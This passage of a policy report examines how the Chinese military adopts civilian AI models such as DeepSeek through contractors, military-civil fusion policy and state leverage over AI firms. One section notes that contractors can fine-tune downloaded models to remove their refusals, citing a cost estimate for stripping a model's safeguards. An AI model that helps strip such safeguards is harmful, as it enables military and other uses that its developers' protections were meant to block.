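It's much less clear how many of these systems work. A notice describes what a unit wants, and Reuters couldn't establish whether contractors had built all the products in the documents it reviewed. Some published claims about results are doubtful. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. That is about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison can't be with the way staff officers normally plan. NORINCO's P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometers per hour, is supposedly powered by DeepSeek, but it's not clear what the model does. A large language model is usually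 too slow to steer, so it may only interpret orders or plan routes.

### From a download to a working tool

The PLA can use a company's model without the company's involvement. For example, a contractor could fill the August 2025 request for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis roughly as follows.

The contractor downloads the weights from a public website. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on a portable drive. The contractor checks the files for tampering and malicious code, then carries the drive to the military's isolated network and copies the files onto its servers.

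The servers need enough chips to hold the model in memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so DeepSeek-R1 needs at least nine, and more to serve many users at once. Smaller models need far fewer. The laboratory that posted the May 2025 request wanted sixteen H100s for DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, whose weights would fit on three at two bytes per parameter. That would have left plenty of room for further training on its own data. But the laboratory could not have built a rival to DeepSeek, because sixteen H100s at 35 percent utilization would need about 19 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

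DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If so, a PLA laboratory was asking for American chips to run a model that Meta had largely built.

Next, the contractor connects the model to the unit's documents, usually through retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When an officer asks a question, the software does the same to the question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds their text to the model's prompt. The model then answers from those passages.

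Retrieval also avoids the risk that the model will leak secrets from its training data, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The secrets stay in a separate store, and the software can search only the documents that a given officer is cleared to read. The contractor can still train the model further to teach it a new skill or military vocabulary, and can also remove its tendency to refuse certain requests. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

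Finally, the contractor builds tools around the model. A language model is poor at calculating flight paths, for instance, but it can pass the coordinates to an ordinary program and explain the result. Other software can turn its answers into reports in the unit's format. Much of the contractor's work goes into these tools, since the model itself is free.

No one has to pay DeepSeek or tell it about any of this. The model sends nothing back to its developer, and the developer can't switch it off. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and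 would probably continue to. A notice that names DeepSeek is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu, which would be direct contact with a developer.

A model on an isolated network can't look anything up on the internet, and upgrading it requires someone to bring in a new model by hand and test it with the unit's tools. A unit that installed GLM in October 2024 and never replaced it would now be using a model far worse than Kimi K3. The public can download a new model on the day of its release, so many PLA units are probably behind an ordinary Chinese software company in general-purpose AI. How far behind depends on how often they update, which isn't in the notices.

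### Shanxi 100 Trust and the choice of chips

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology is the best-known of the contractors that do this work. It has 266 employees, is based in Shanxi province and won one of the largest PLA contracts involving DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it is the only wholly private firm in a national program to replace foreign computer technology, and it is eligible for classified projects. Its machines mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. It also has contracts worth tens of millions of yuan to supply AI hardware to the PLA and defense companies such as CASC.

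Jamestown took these contracts as a sign that traditional suppliers couldn't meet the military's demand. Four months later, in February 2026, the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents with a bid. The policy analyst Charles Sun examines the case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), reprinted by QOSHE. He argues that small private firms win contracts because they can install a free model faster than a large state company can, but that this emphasis on speed also rewards firms that exaggerate their abilities. The ban suggests that the PLA has trouble judging its suppliers and that the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the military can do with AI, though it doesn't prove that 100 Trust's earlier systems were bad.

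Sunny Cheung of Jamestown told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, and 100 Trust's reliance on Huawei fits that account. But military researchers were still using Nvidia chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from NUDT and the Seven Sons universities over about two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the researchers had obtained their chips before then.

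The two findings are compatible, since a contractor that sells to the PLA has a political reason to advertise Chinese parts, while a researcher may just use whatever the laboratory already owns. McFaul and Bresnick found many requests that required Chinese technology, but also hundreds from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American AI hardware. A US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that the PLA is seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese ones still lag, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

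Nvidia told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new, and that China has more than enough chips of its own for military use. This is fairly convincing for running models, since a few dozen chips of either kind can serve an office or a laboratory. The patents don't include the number of chips the researchers had, so they aren't evidence of a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

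### What PLA authors think of DeepSeek

PLA researchers have often praised DeepSeek in print, mainly because it needs less computing power than its rivals and runs on Chinese chips. Researchers at NUDT wrote that its design takes about 40 percent less energy to train than models in GPT-4's class. It's hard to see how they could know, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training energy. Another paper described DeepSeek as about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and therefore small enough for drones. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size either, and a model with 671 gigabytes of weights won't fit on a small drone, though one of DeepSeek's much smaller distilled models might.

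Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and weapons. They preferred V3 for those, according to Jamestown, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They were wrong about size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and the two models are the same size. R1 differs in writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more time and computing power.

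Defense research institutes also complained that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests were too small to support confident conclusions. Some authors worried that the openness of DeepSeek's models would help an enemy, who could download the same weights and search in private for inputs that make the PLA's model fail. Others feared that data would leak or that officers would rely on decisions no one could explain.

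Most of these objections apply to using a language model in combat. A ten-second delay or an occasional strange answer matters much less when translating a document or drafting a medical record, because a person can check the result. That may be why so many of the notices in the table are for desk work. A state-built model of the same kind would have most of the same problems on a battlefield, even if it were somewhat more capable than DeepSeek's.

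## How military-civil fusion moves technology into the military

A contractor can put DeepSeek's weights on a military network without DeepSeek's help, but most technology is harder to transfer. A company that wants to sell the PLA a drone-control system or a sonar classifier needs permission to bid, access to secret requirements and often some military data. The Chinese government has spent decades trying to make such deals easier, and has called this effort military-civil fusion since 2007.

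The policy is mostly relevant to an access lead, because its purpose is to let the state use what companies have. It also suggests that companies may have the better technology. Leaders who thought their own arms industry was ahead in AI would have less reason to open it to outsiders, and Probasco and colleagues note that the defense conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the AI-related technologies the PLA wants.

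### From Deng Xiaoping to the 15th Five-Year Plan

At first, the policy mainly moved technology out of the arms industry. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. Deng hoped this would help the economy and make the manufacturers more efficient. According to McFaul and colleagues, Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and his officials studied how other countries, including the United States, combined civilian and military resources.

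Xi Jinping greatly expanded military-civil fusion. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes how the PLA broke up its corruption-prone General Armaments Department in 2016 and gave much of the work to a new Equipment Development Department. The reforms also introduced online procurement platforms, pricing rules for civilian contractors and catalogs of the equipment the military wanted. By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial bases, where civilian firms could get tax breaks and subsidies for entering the defense supply chain.

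The policy covered AI early on. Lee (2023) explains in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that the government's 2017 plan for AI called for military and civilian researchers to share resources and adapt each other's results for their own use. Lee also cites an estimate by the scholar Tai Ming Cheung that China's long-term goal was to reach 70 to 80 percent of the American level of integration. It's not obvious how anyone would measure that, but the estimate suggests that Chinese planners were trying to catch up with an American practice.

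Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, though they think the goals haven't changed. Asia Times suggests that Beijing may want to remove a source of tension with Washington.

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2030, has a chapter on military-civil fusion that refers to "integrated" national strategies and capabilities instead of using the term. Most of the chapter is familiar: common military and civilian standards, better management of equipment purchases, and joint use of important facilities and general-purpose equipment. The main addition is a "green channel", or fast track, for bringing advanced civilian technology into the military. The plan doesn't specify which of the usual steps a company could skip.

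Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that no earlier five-year plan under Xi had mentioned green channels, and takes their inclusion as a sign that civilian firms still face obstacles. That seems right, since a fast track would be unnecessary if the ordinary route worked well.

The newest procurement rules focus more on suppliers' honesty than on their access to contracts. In December 2025, the Equipment Development Department issued conduct norms that require "honest quotations" to stop suppliers from inflating prices, according to The National Interest's *The Chinese Military's Rotten Core* (2026). A law on military-civil fusion has circulated in draft since 2018, but the government had not published it as of January 2026. Without a law, a private company presumably has little to rely on in a dispute with a military customer.

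### Licenses and secrecy clearances

Before a company can do sensitive work, officials have to approve it as a supplier and clear it to handle secrets. A cleared company can learn details the military would leave out of a public notice, such as which enemy radar a system has to recognize.

By 2019 the authorities had approved only about 2,000 civilian firms as defense suppliers. The number has grown since, but Liao and Arostegui still list complex licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection of intellectual property as barriers to entry. Weak intellectual property protection probably worries AI companies in particular, because a competitor can copy software more easily than a jet engine.

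The military has tried to simplify the process. Grevatt's *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors* describes a trial that the Equipment Development Department launched under the previous five-year plan to make registration easier for companies that work mainly in civilian technology. The trial evidently didn't solve the problem, since the PLA's own newspaper was still reporting on efforts to improve supplier certification in 2025, according to Tang.

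A clearance guarantees little about a contractor. It is supposed to establish that the company can keep secrets, not that its software works. The PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust over a false bid, even though the company was cleared and claims that Xi reviewed its products three times. According to Charles Sun's article, which QOSHE reprinted, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department issued the ban, which applies to every branch of the military and also covers the company's legal representative and its bidding agent.

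Some cleared companies don't keep secrets either. In 2024 investigators linked a major leak of classified information to China Far East International Tendering, which was handling purchases for a unit of the PLA's former Strategic Support Force. The company marketed itself as a civilian contractor, but it was a subsidiary of the defense conglomerate CETC. Liao and Arostegui use the case to show that blurred ownership creates security risks. The case may also have made officials more cautious about truly private companies.

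### Open tenders and private invitations

Open tenders let new suppliers compete for military work. In one round, the Equipment Development Department invited private companies to join research and development projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million), Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post.

Companies compete for very small public contracts partly because the first one may bring later benefits worth more than the contract itself. McFaul and colleagues explain that doing well on a public contract can give a supplier access to work that the PLA offers by invitation or to a single company. Such contracts can also have higher profit margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies and some prestige.

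PIESAT, the listed satellite-data company, seems well placed to make this move. Its public contracts include a $572,622 system for data analysis and AI, and software to analyze data about the sea. It also sells automatic target recognition and combat simulations, and it has partnerships with three defense conglomerates. The public platform wouldn't show any further work PIESAT has won by invitation, so the public record may understate what established private suppliers do, and outsiders can't tell how often a small contract leads to a large one.

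Private companies have much less access to contracts for major weapons. In the past, only the state conglomerates could compete for most of these contracts, and the PLA usually chose a supplier without open bidding. The combat drone that Sichuan Tengden sold to the Rocket Force is a rare exception.

### Joint research and direct contact

Joint research can transfer methods and skilled people as well as products, while contracts mostly deliver products. Private companies run a growing number of China's State Key Laboratories, which bring together researchers from different kinds of institutions. By mid-2019 the government had chosen 15 companies to lead areas of AI such as autonomous driving and video sensing, and expected them to share their tools. Lee describes both programs as part of a general effort to develop AI, so any benefit to the PLA may be indirect.

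The military connection is clearer at universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution with a strong AI program, has research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups. In 2022 its president publicly promoted its work on military-civil fusion. In a notice from November 2023, the PLA awarded the university a contract to study how to control a decision-making neural network. Tsinghua, where Zhipu originated, won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think could help test the drones' targeting systems.

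Military work is risky for Chinese universities because they also depend on foreign partners. After a 2024 report by a US House committee criticized the Chinese universities' defense ties, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. A university that values its place in international AI research therefore has a reason to limit its military projects, or at least to keep quiet about them.

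Joint laboratories between the PLA and the companies with the best models are much harder to find. Alibaba formed a joint venture with the arms maker NORINCO to provide satellite positioning and data-mining services. But that was a business venture, and much of the technology probably went from NORINCO to Alibaba's civilian customers.

Some reported contact is less formal. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), which summarizes the House committees' findings. No one has disclosed what they discussed. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a declassified White House memo alleging that Alibaba employees had provided advanced AI services to the PLA. Alibaba rejected the allegation.

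Direct contact could give the PLA things that published weights can't, such as an unreleased model or help from the engineers who built one. That would considerably strengthen the case for an access lead, but neither report includes evidence that the PLA received an unreleased model.

### Computing centers, people and standards

The new five-year plan provides for joint use of facilities, which could in principle include state computing centers. A military institute might rent time on a cluster like the Sugon 8000, train a radar model on public images, and carry the finished weights to an isolated network. It would be much more reluctant to load secret recordings onto a machine that companies and individuals also use. No one seems to have documented a PLA project on such a cluster.

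Sun argues that the state also influences private contractors through their choice of chips. American export controls have made Nvidia chips harder to get, so firms that want government work have moved to Huawei's. Sun thinks using Huawei chips may have become an unofficial condition for winning contracts. The main example is 100 Trust, but it buys and sells hardware, so it provides little evidence about shared computing centers.

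Shared computing is probably not very important for specialized military systems. Radar models take so little computing to train that a PLA team needs good images far more than it needs a supercomputer. Shared computing would matter more if the PLA wanted to train a large language model.

Sichuan Tengden is the best example of technology moving with people, in this case from the state to a private company. Its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute in Chengdu and helped design the J-10 fighter before bringing that experience to the new company in 2016. The Rocket Force has since flown the company's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

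The PLA also recruits civilians to supervise its suppliers. Each service has representatives who oversee contracts and production, and by 2022 roughly 80 percent of them were civilians on contract, according to Liao and Arostegui. Many came straight from private companies, so they could bring technical knowledge that officers lack. But they have often lacked a proper understanding of military procedures, and even state media have called for them to have more military and political training. Staff shortages have also caused heavy workloads and high turnover. There seems to be no documented case of companies such as DeepSeek lending their engineers to the PLA.

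Common standards should make it easier to use civilian products in military systems. If a company's image-recognition software and a military drone use the same data format, for example, a contractor can connect them without rebuilding either. Tang lists common standards among the items carried over from earlier plans. China is developing an extensive set of technical standards for AI, but when Lee wrote in 2023, it was unclear how the civilian rules would apply to the PLA, which is outside the country's general system of data regulation.

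China's military and civilian companies share no well-known official standard for AI, but popular civilian models partly serve as one. In January 2026, for example, a military unit asked for servers that could run Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system, using civilian products as its specification.

### From arms makers to civilian markets

The conglomerates' structure still reflects Deng's original policy. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and its products range from military radars to power plant equipment. An institute can develop a sensor with military funding and sell a civilian version through a subsidiary. The sales help pay for engineers and factories, and the institute can use later improvements to the civilian version in its military products.

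The 2017 AI plan also called for defense AI to find civilian uses, and Lee thinks its drafters had in mind how much American industry had gained from military research. It's hard to see much effect on general-purpose models. None of the leading developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, grew out of a defense institute.

Commercial subsidiaries also make it harder to judge how far the policy has opened the market. Liao and Arostegui warn that many supposedly private firms in sensitive sectors belong to state conglomerates. If so, some of the apparent growth in private supply comes from state industry.

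### Does the policy work?

People who think fusion is working can point to the many small companies that now sell AI to the PLA and to the military's quick adoption of DeepSeek. McFaul and colleagues think their data could mean that China has partly succeeded in creating competition in an inefficient industry. Liao and Arostegui are much more skeptical, but even they credit the reforms with visible research results, including swarms of unmanned vehicles and AI for command and intelligence.

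Skeptics mainly argue that the people who benefit from the old system still run it. Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the defense industry and have privileged access to state finance. Their executives hold the rank of vice minister, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. According to Liao and Arostegui, the resulting contracts often have vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines. A private company gains little from having a better product if the buyer never measures performance.

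Corruption is the other major problem. Xi removed nine senior military leaders just before a party meeting in October 2025, after earlier purges in the Rocket Force and the Equipment Development Department. The purges have also reached industry. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch* that the National People's Congress expelled senior defense-industry officials early in 2026.

Analysts disagree about how the purges affect private suppliers. Liao and Arostegui think that loyalty campaigns discourage the risk-taking a modern military needs. An official who fears investigation may well prefer a familiar state supplier. Sun argues that the purges have helped small firms that can deliver quickly, by breaking up the personal networks that established firms used to win contracts. Both effects are plausible, and the available evidence doesn't show which is larger.

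Weak data sharing is a more serious obstacle for AI than for most technology. A company can build a truck to a written specification, but it needs the navy's recordings to train a sonar classifier. The new plan calls for the armed forces to make better use of their data but doesn't explain how outsiders would get access to it. The PLA has also had trouble using its own data. Lee cites a 2018 Chinese assessment that found the PLA had too few AI tools to process what its ships, aircraft and satellites were already collecting.

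Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides look at different purchases. McFaul and colleagues studied AI contracts, most of them small, and they agree that state firms are still protected from competition for major weapons. One of the skeptics' main examples is the slow development of engines for the J-20 stealth fighter. Private firms could be doing well in software while the state conglomerates keep the contracts for aircraft and missiles, and software matters more for the transfer of AI.

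It is harder to show that the policy caused any of this. McFaul and colleagues found that 73 of the 243 private vendors they studied were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was expanding fusion. The policy may have drawn new companies into defense work, but China's technology industry was also growing very fast in those years, and firms founded much later had less time to win contracts by 2024. McFaul and colleagues consider it unclear whether the policy is responsible. A better test would compare the vendors' founding dates with those of similar companies that never sold to the military. If a much larger share of the military suppliers were founded in those three years, that would be stronger evidence that the policy had an effect.

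The PLA's use of DeepSeek is limited evidence that military-civil fusion works. Ordinary market growth produced the model, and DeepSeek published its weights for everyone, so the most important transfer happened without the policy's help. The policy probably did help contractors install the model, and may partly explain how quickly they did it, since military units could advertise the work on an online platform that dates from the reforms and private companies could bid.

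### How American military buying differs

China is not alone in opening military purchasing to civilian companies. The United States has similar problems with slow procurement and entrenched suppliers. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) describes how the 2026 defense authorization act expanded the use of "commercial solutions openings", a faster way for the military to buy commercial technology. China has also copied American methods, including public contests that help the authorities find promising AI teams.

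The US and China differ more in how they deal with their best AI developers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Asia Times, citing congressional researchers, reports that Anthropic's Claude became the department's most widely used frontier model and that the military used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The PLA's public purchases mostly involve little-known contractors that install models anyone can download. If the PLA has comparable contracts with DeepSeek or Moonshot, they aren't public.

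American companies can also refuse a military customer openly, though they may lose government business. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its models, although the military reportedly kept using Claude to select targets in Iran. No leading Chinese developer seems to have had a similar public dispute with the PLA. A refusal by DeepSeek would also have less practical effect, because the PLA could keep using the models DeepSeek has already published and would lose access to later ones only if DeepSeek stopped publishing them.

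## How far the state owns and controls private AI companies

The PLA needs a company's cooperation to get anything the company hasn't published, such as an unreleased model or chatbot users' data. The state has four kinds of leverage that might secure this cooperation: shares in the company, laws that compel firms to help, pressure from regulators and the Communist Party, and influence over chips, computing power and customers. Shares are probably the weakest of the four, though they get much of the attention.

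### Shareholding

*Built and Owned* (2026), a study by the corporate data company WireScreen, traces the owners of five leading Chinese AI start-ups as of August 2026. Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. But several are funds and partnerships with their own investors, and by tracing these, WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1 percent of the company indirectly.

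The largest of these holders is the national pension fund, with 7.4 percent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 percent, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's shares in many companies, has 1.3 percent. The city of Yangzhou has 1 percent. There is no sign that these bodies act together, and a pension fund presumably invests mainly for returns. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has 51.8 percent.

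DeepSeek's latest funding round shows how to calculate an indirect stake. The new investors put their money into a partnership that holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and the state-controlled operator China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent of the partnership's capital, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek is therefore 0.173 × 0.077, or about 1.3 percent. If the government owned 70 percent of China Mobile, its share of DeepSeek by this route would be about 0.9 percent. An analyst reaches a total like Moonshot's 18.1 percent by repeating this calculation for every ownership chain that ends at a government body and adding up the results.

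China Mobile doesn't get 1.3 percent of the votes, though. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reported that a managing partner runs the partnership and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99 percent of that managing partner. The second-round investors have no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). They have a claim on DeepSeek's future profits, but Liang makes the decisions.

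Even so, the state's financial share of DeepSeek has grown quickly. State investors provided about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its second round, up from 2 percent in the first, according to a report by The Information summarized in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨 2026). Since 27 percent of 17.3 percent is 4.7 percent, state-linked investors probably now hold about 5 percent of the company. Much of this belongs to state-controlled companies such as China Mobile. WireScreen counts such companies separately from government bodies, so the 5 percent isn't directly comparable with Moonshot's 18.1 percent.

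| Company | Known state holding | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders who act together, with 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.28% in August 2026, about 5% after the second round | Liang Wenfeng |

One state investor, a national AI fund, did get voting rights in DeepSeek. It invested roughly 1 billion yuan in the company's first funding round in June and received a 0.28 percent stake. Tencent invested ten times as much and got no voting rights. The fund can't outvote Liang, but Chinese company law lets direct shareholders see board resolutions and financial reports. These could help the government learn what DeepSeek is doing, but they don't include the company's models.

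DeepSeek also seems to have set the terms of the second round. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), it vetted its investors, gave them little information, and mostly left no room to negotiate when they asked for better conditions. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining through the partnership. The negotiations would probably have gone differently if the state dictated to DeepSeek through its capital.

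The percentages for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover only their Chinese operating companies. Many Chinese start-ups also have a holding company, in a place such as the Cayman Islands, in which foreign venture investors hold their shares. Chinese records don't include these holding companies, so the state's share of Moonshot as a whole could be smaller than 18.1 percent.

WireScreen didn't trace the owners of Alibaba or Baidu because its study was about start-ups, so neither company has a comparable total. Alibaba told a US court that American financial institutions such as BlackRock, J.P. Morgan and Citigroup dominate its shareholder base, according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*. Banks often hold shares for clients, so a Chinese state investor could still own some of these shares. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has shares that carry extra votes.

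A small stake in the right subsidiary may matter more than a large one held through funds. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A similar stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a board seat. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a legal study based on corporate constitutions and contracts, found that the state usually holds a minority of an AI firm's shares and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while founders run the business. A board seat could let the state learn about an unreleased model early. But the known 1 percent stakes are in media businesses, so the officials behind them probably cared more about what people can read and watch than about AI models.

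### What the law requires

American officials cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) more often than any other law. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep secret what they learn of it. According to China Justice Observer's summary, another article lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organization. The law doesn't define "necessary" or give companies a clear procedure for refusing. The penalties are fairly mild, with up to fifteen days' detention for obstruction that doesn't amount to a crime.

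The law covers only intelligence work. An agency could probably invoke it to get an unreleased model for sorting intercepted messages, but on a plain reading, a military hospital couldn't use it to get help with its records. The law also keeps military intelligence separate from the civilian agencies. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that only the Central Military Commission directs the PLA's intelligence bodies. A model that China's civilian spy agency obtained from Moonshot therefore wouldn't automatically reach the PLA.

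The National Defense Mobilization Law gives the state much broader powers, but mainly in a crisis. Under the original 2010 law, the national legislature's standing committee decides on a mobilization and the president proclaims it, as the Library of Congress (2010) explained. A mobilization committee can then issue directives to businesses. A revised version took effect on October 1, 2026. It widens the grounds for mobilization beyond threats to sovereignty and territory, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026).

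The revised law requires companies and citizens to prepare in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once a mobilization begins. According to *China National Defense Mobilization law*, an analysis by the Indian think tank CPPR, even a county government may requisition civilian resources if the state's reserves fall short. Datenna (2026) reports that Article 60's list of industries that must serve includes telecommunications, network security, energy and defense research. The list doesn't name AI. Alibaba's cloud business might well count as telecommunications, but it's less obvious that Moonshot would.

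The state could requisition computers more easily than models. A separate chapter of the revised law covers civilian facilities and equipment, which clearly include data centers. Thorne told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024) that the system covers private as well as public resources, and emergencies other than war. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, requires governments that requisition property to pay fair compensation for direct economic losses. If the PLA took over a cluster for three months, an accountant could estimate the lost rent. Pricing a copy of a secret model would be much harder, since the company would still have the original.

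After the revised law drew attention in Taiwan and the West, the state-backed Global Times rejected the more alarming readings of it, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. According to the same article, Beijing often writes into national law what local officials already do, and the courts aren't meaningfully independent of the party. A company therefore has little reason to expect a judge to enforce the limits in these laws. Still, mobilization is a formal act that other countries would notice, so this law is a poor explanation for how the PLA could have secretly obtained a company's models in peacetime.

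The data laws apply in peacetime. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through a strict approval process. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes a file of model weights. The Cybersecurity Law similarly requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support. Neither provision mentions the PLA, so an ordinary military unit would have to go through the police or state security, or rely on some other law.

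There is no well-known case of a Chinese company having to hand over an unreleased model under any of these laws. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the intelligence law would require the company to keep it secret. A company could also agree to an informal request, which would leave no order to discover.

### Regulators and the party

Chinese regulators can do a company more harm than fifteen days' detention would. In November 2020, they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. They did both without owning Alibaba. An executive who remembers this would think carefully before refusing a request from the military, whether or not the law required compliance.

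AI companies must file public models with regulators before launch, which gives the state a more routine form of control over them. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyzed more than 6,000 of these filings, up to November 2025. Filing usually takes two to five months. Regulators use the process mainly to watch for effects on public opinion and social stability, so it has little to do with military usefulness.

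Registration gives the state limited information about the best models. The registry lists model families and leaves out most updates, so DeepSeek V3 and R1 appear as a single "DeepSeek" entry. It doesn't cover models that companies use only internally, and there is no indication that developers have to submit their weights. Regulators could learn more by asking questions during a review, or delay a launch while another agency looked into the model. But a company developing a much better model wouldn't have to register it until it was ready to offer the model to the public.

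The party's direct presence among AI leaders seems limited. The news site The Wire China profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in February 2025, and WireScreen counted seven party members among them. Most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors, and only one was a chief executive. Founders who aren't members may still take the party's wishes seriously. The party also sets up cells inside private companies that have at least three party members. It's hard to say how much influence a cell has in an AI laboratory, because companies rarely discuss it.

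Travel limits are a more direct form of control over researchers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. If these accounts are right, officials think the companies have knowledge worth protecting, which is slight evidence against a state laboratory already being well ahead of them. But restricting researchers' travel doesn't give the PLA access to what they know.

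### Chips, computing power and customers

The state can influence which chips companies use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Such an order makes companies more dependent on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and it probably slows their work. It gives the state more influence over how companies build their models, but it doesn't give the state a copy of those models.

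The leading companies depend less on state computing power, since most of China's AI chips seem to be outside state laboratories and centers. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round, partly because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. This suggests that DeepSeek expects to buy its own chips. It would probably manage if the state cut off its access to public clusters.

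Smaller developers are more exposed to state influence. Qian found that several local governments offer vouchers for computing time, and that dozens of cities pay 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each model a company registers. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens, which is a very low bar, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on nearly 1,500 times as many. These sums matter to a start-up. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model, less than the largest payment for registering a single model. They matter much less to DeepSeek, which raised about 2,000 times Hangzhou's 50 million yuan in its second funding round.

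As a customer, the state could ask for special versions of a model or help installing it. The PLA's public AI contracts are too small to give it much influence over DeepSeek or Alibaba, though civilian agencies and state-owned companies may be important customers. The state can also give companies data, but Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what AI firms can do with it, and that the firms often use public, synthetic or company-owned data instead. The companies therefore depend on the state less than the size of China's government would suggest.

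### The Pentagon's list and the companies' denials

Some American officials think the leading companies already help the PLA. Since 2021, Congress has required the Pentagon to list Chinese companies that the military or security forces control, or that contribute to China's defense industry. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to the list, which now has 188 entities. Listed companies can't sign new Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon can't buy their products through third parties either. Other American customers can still buy from them.

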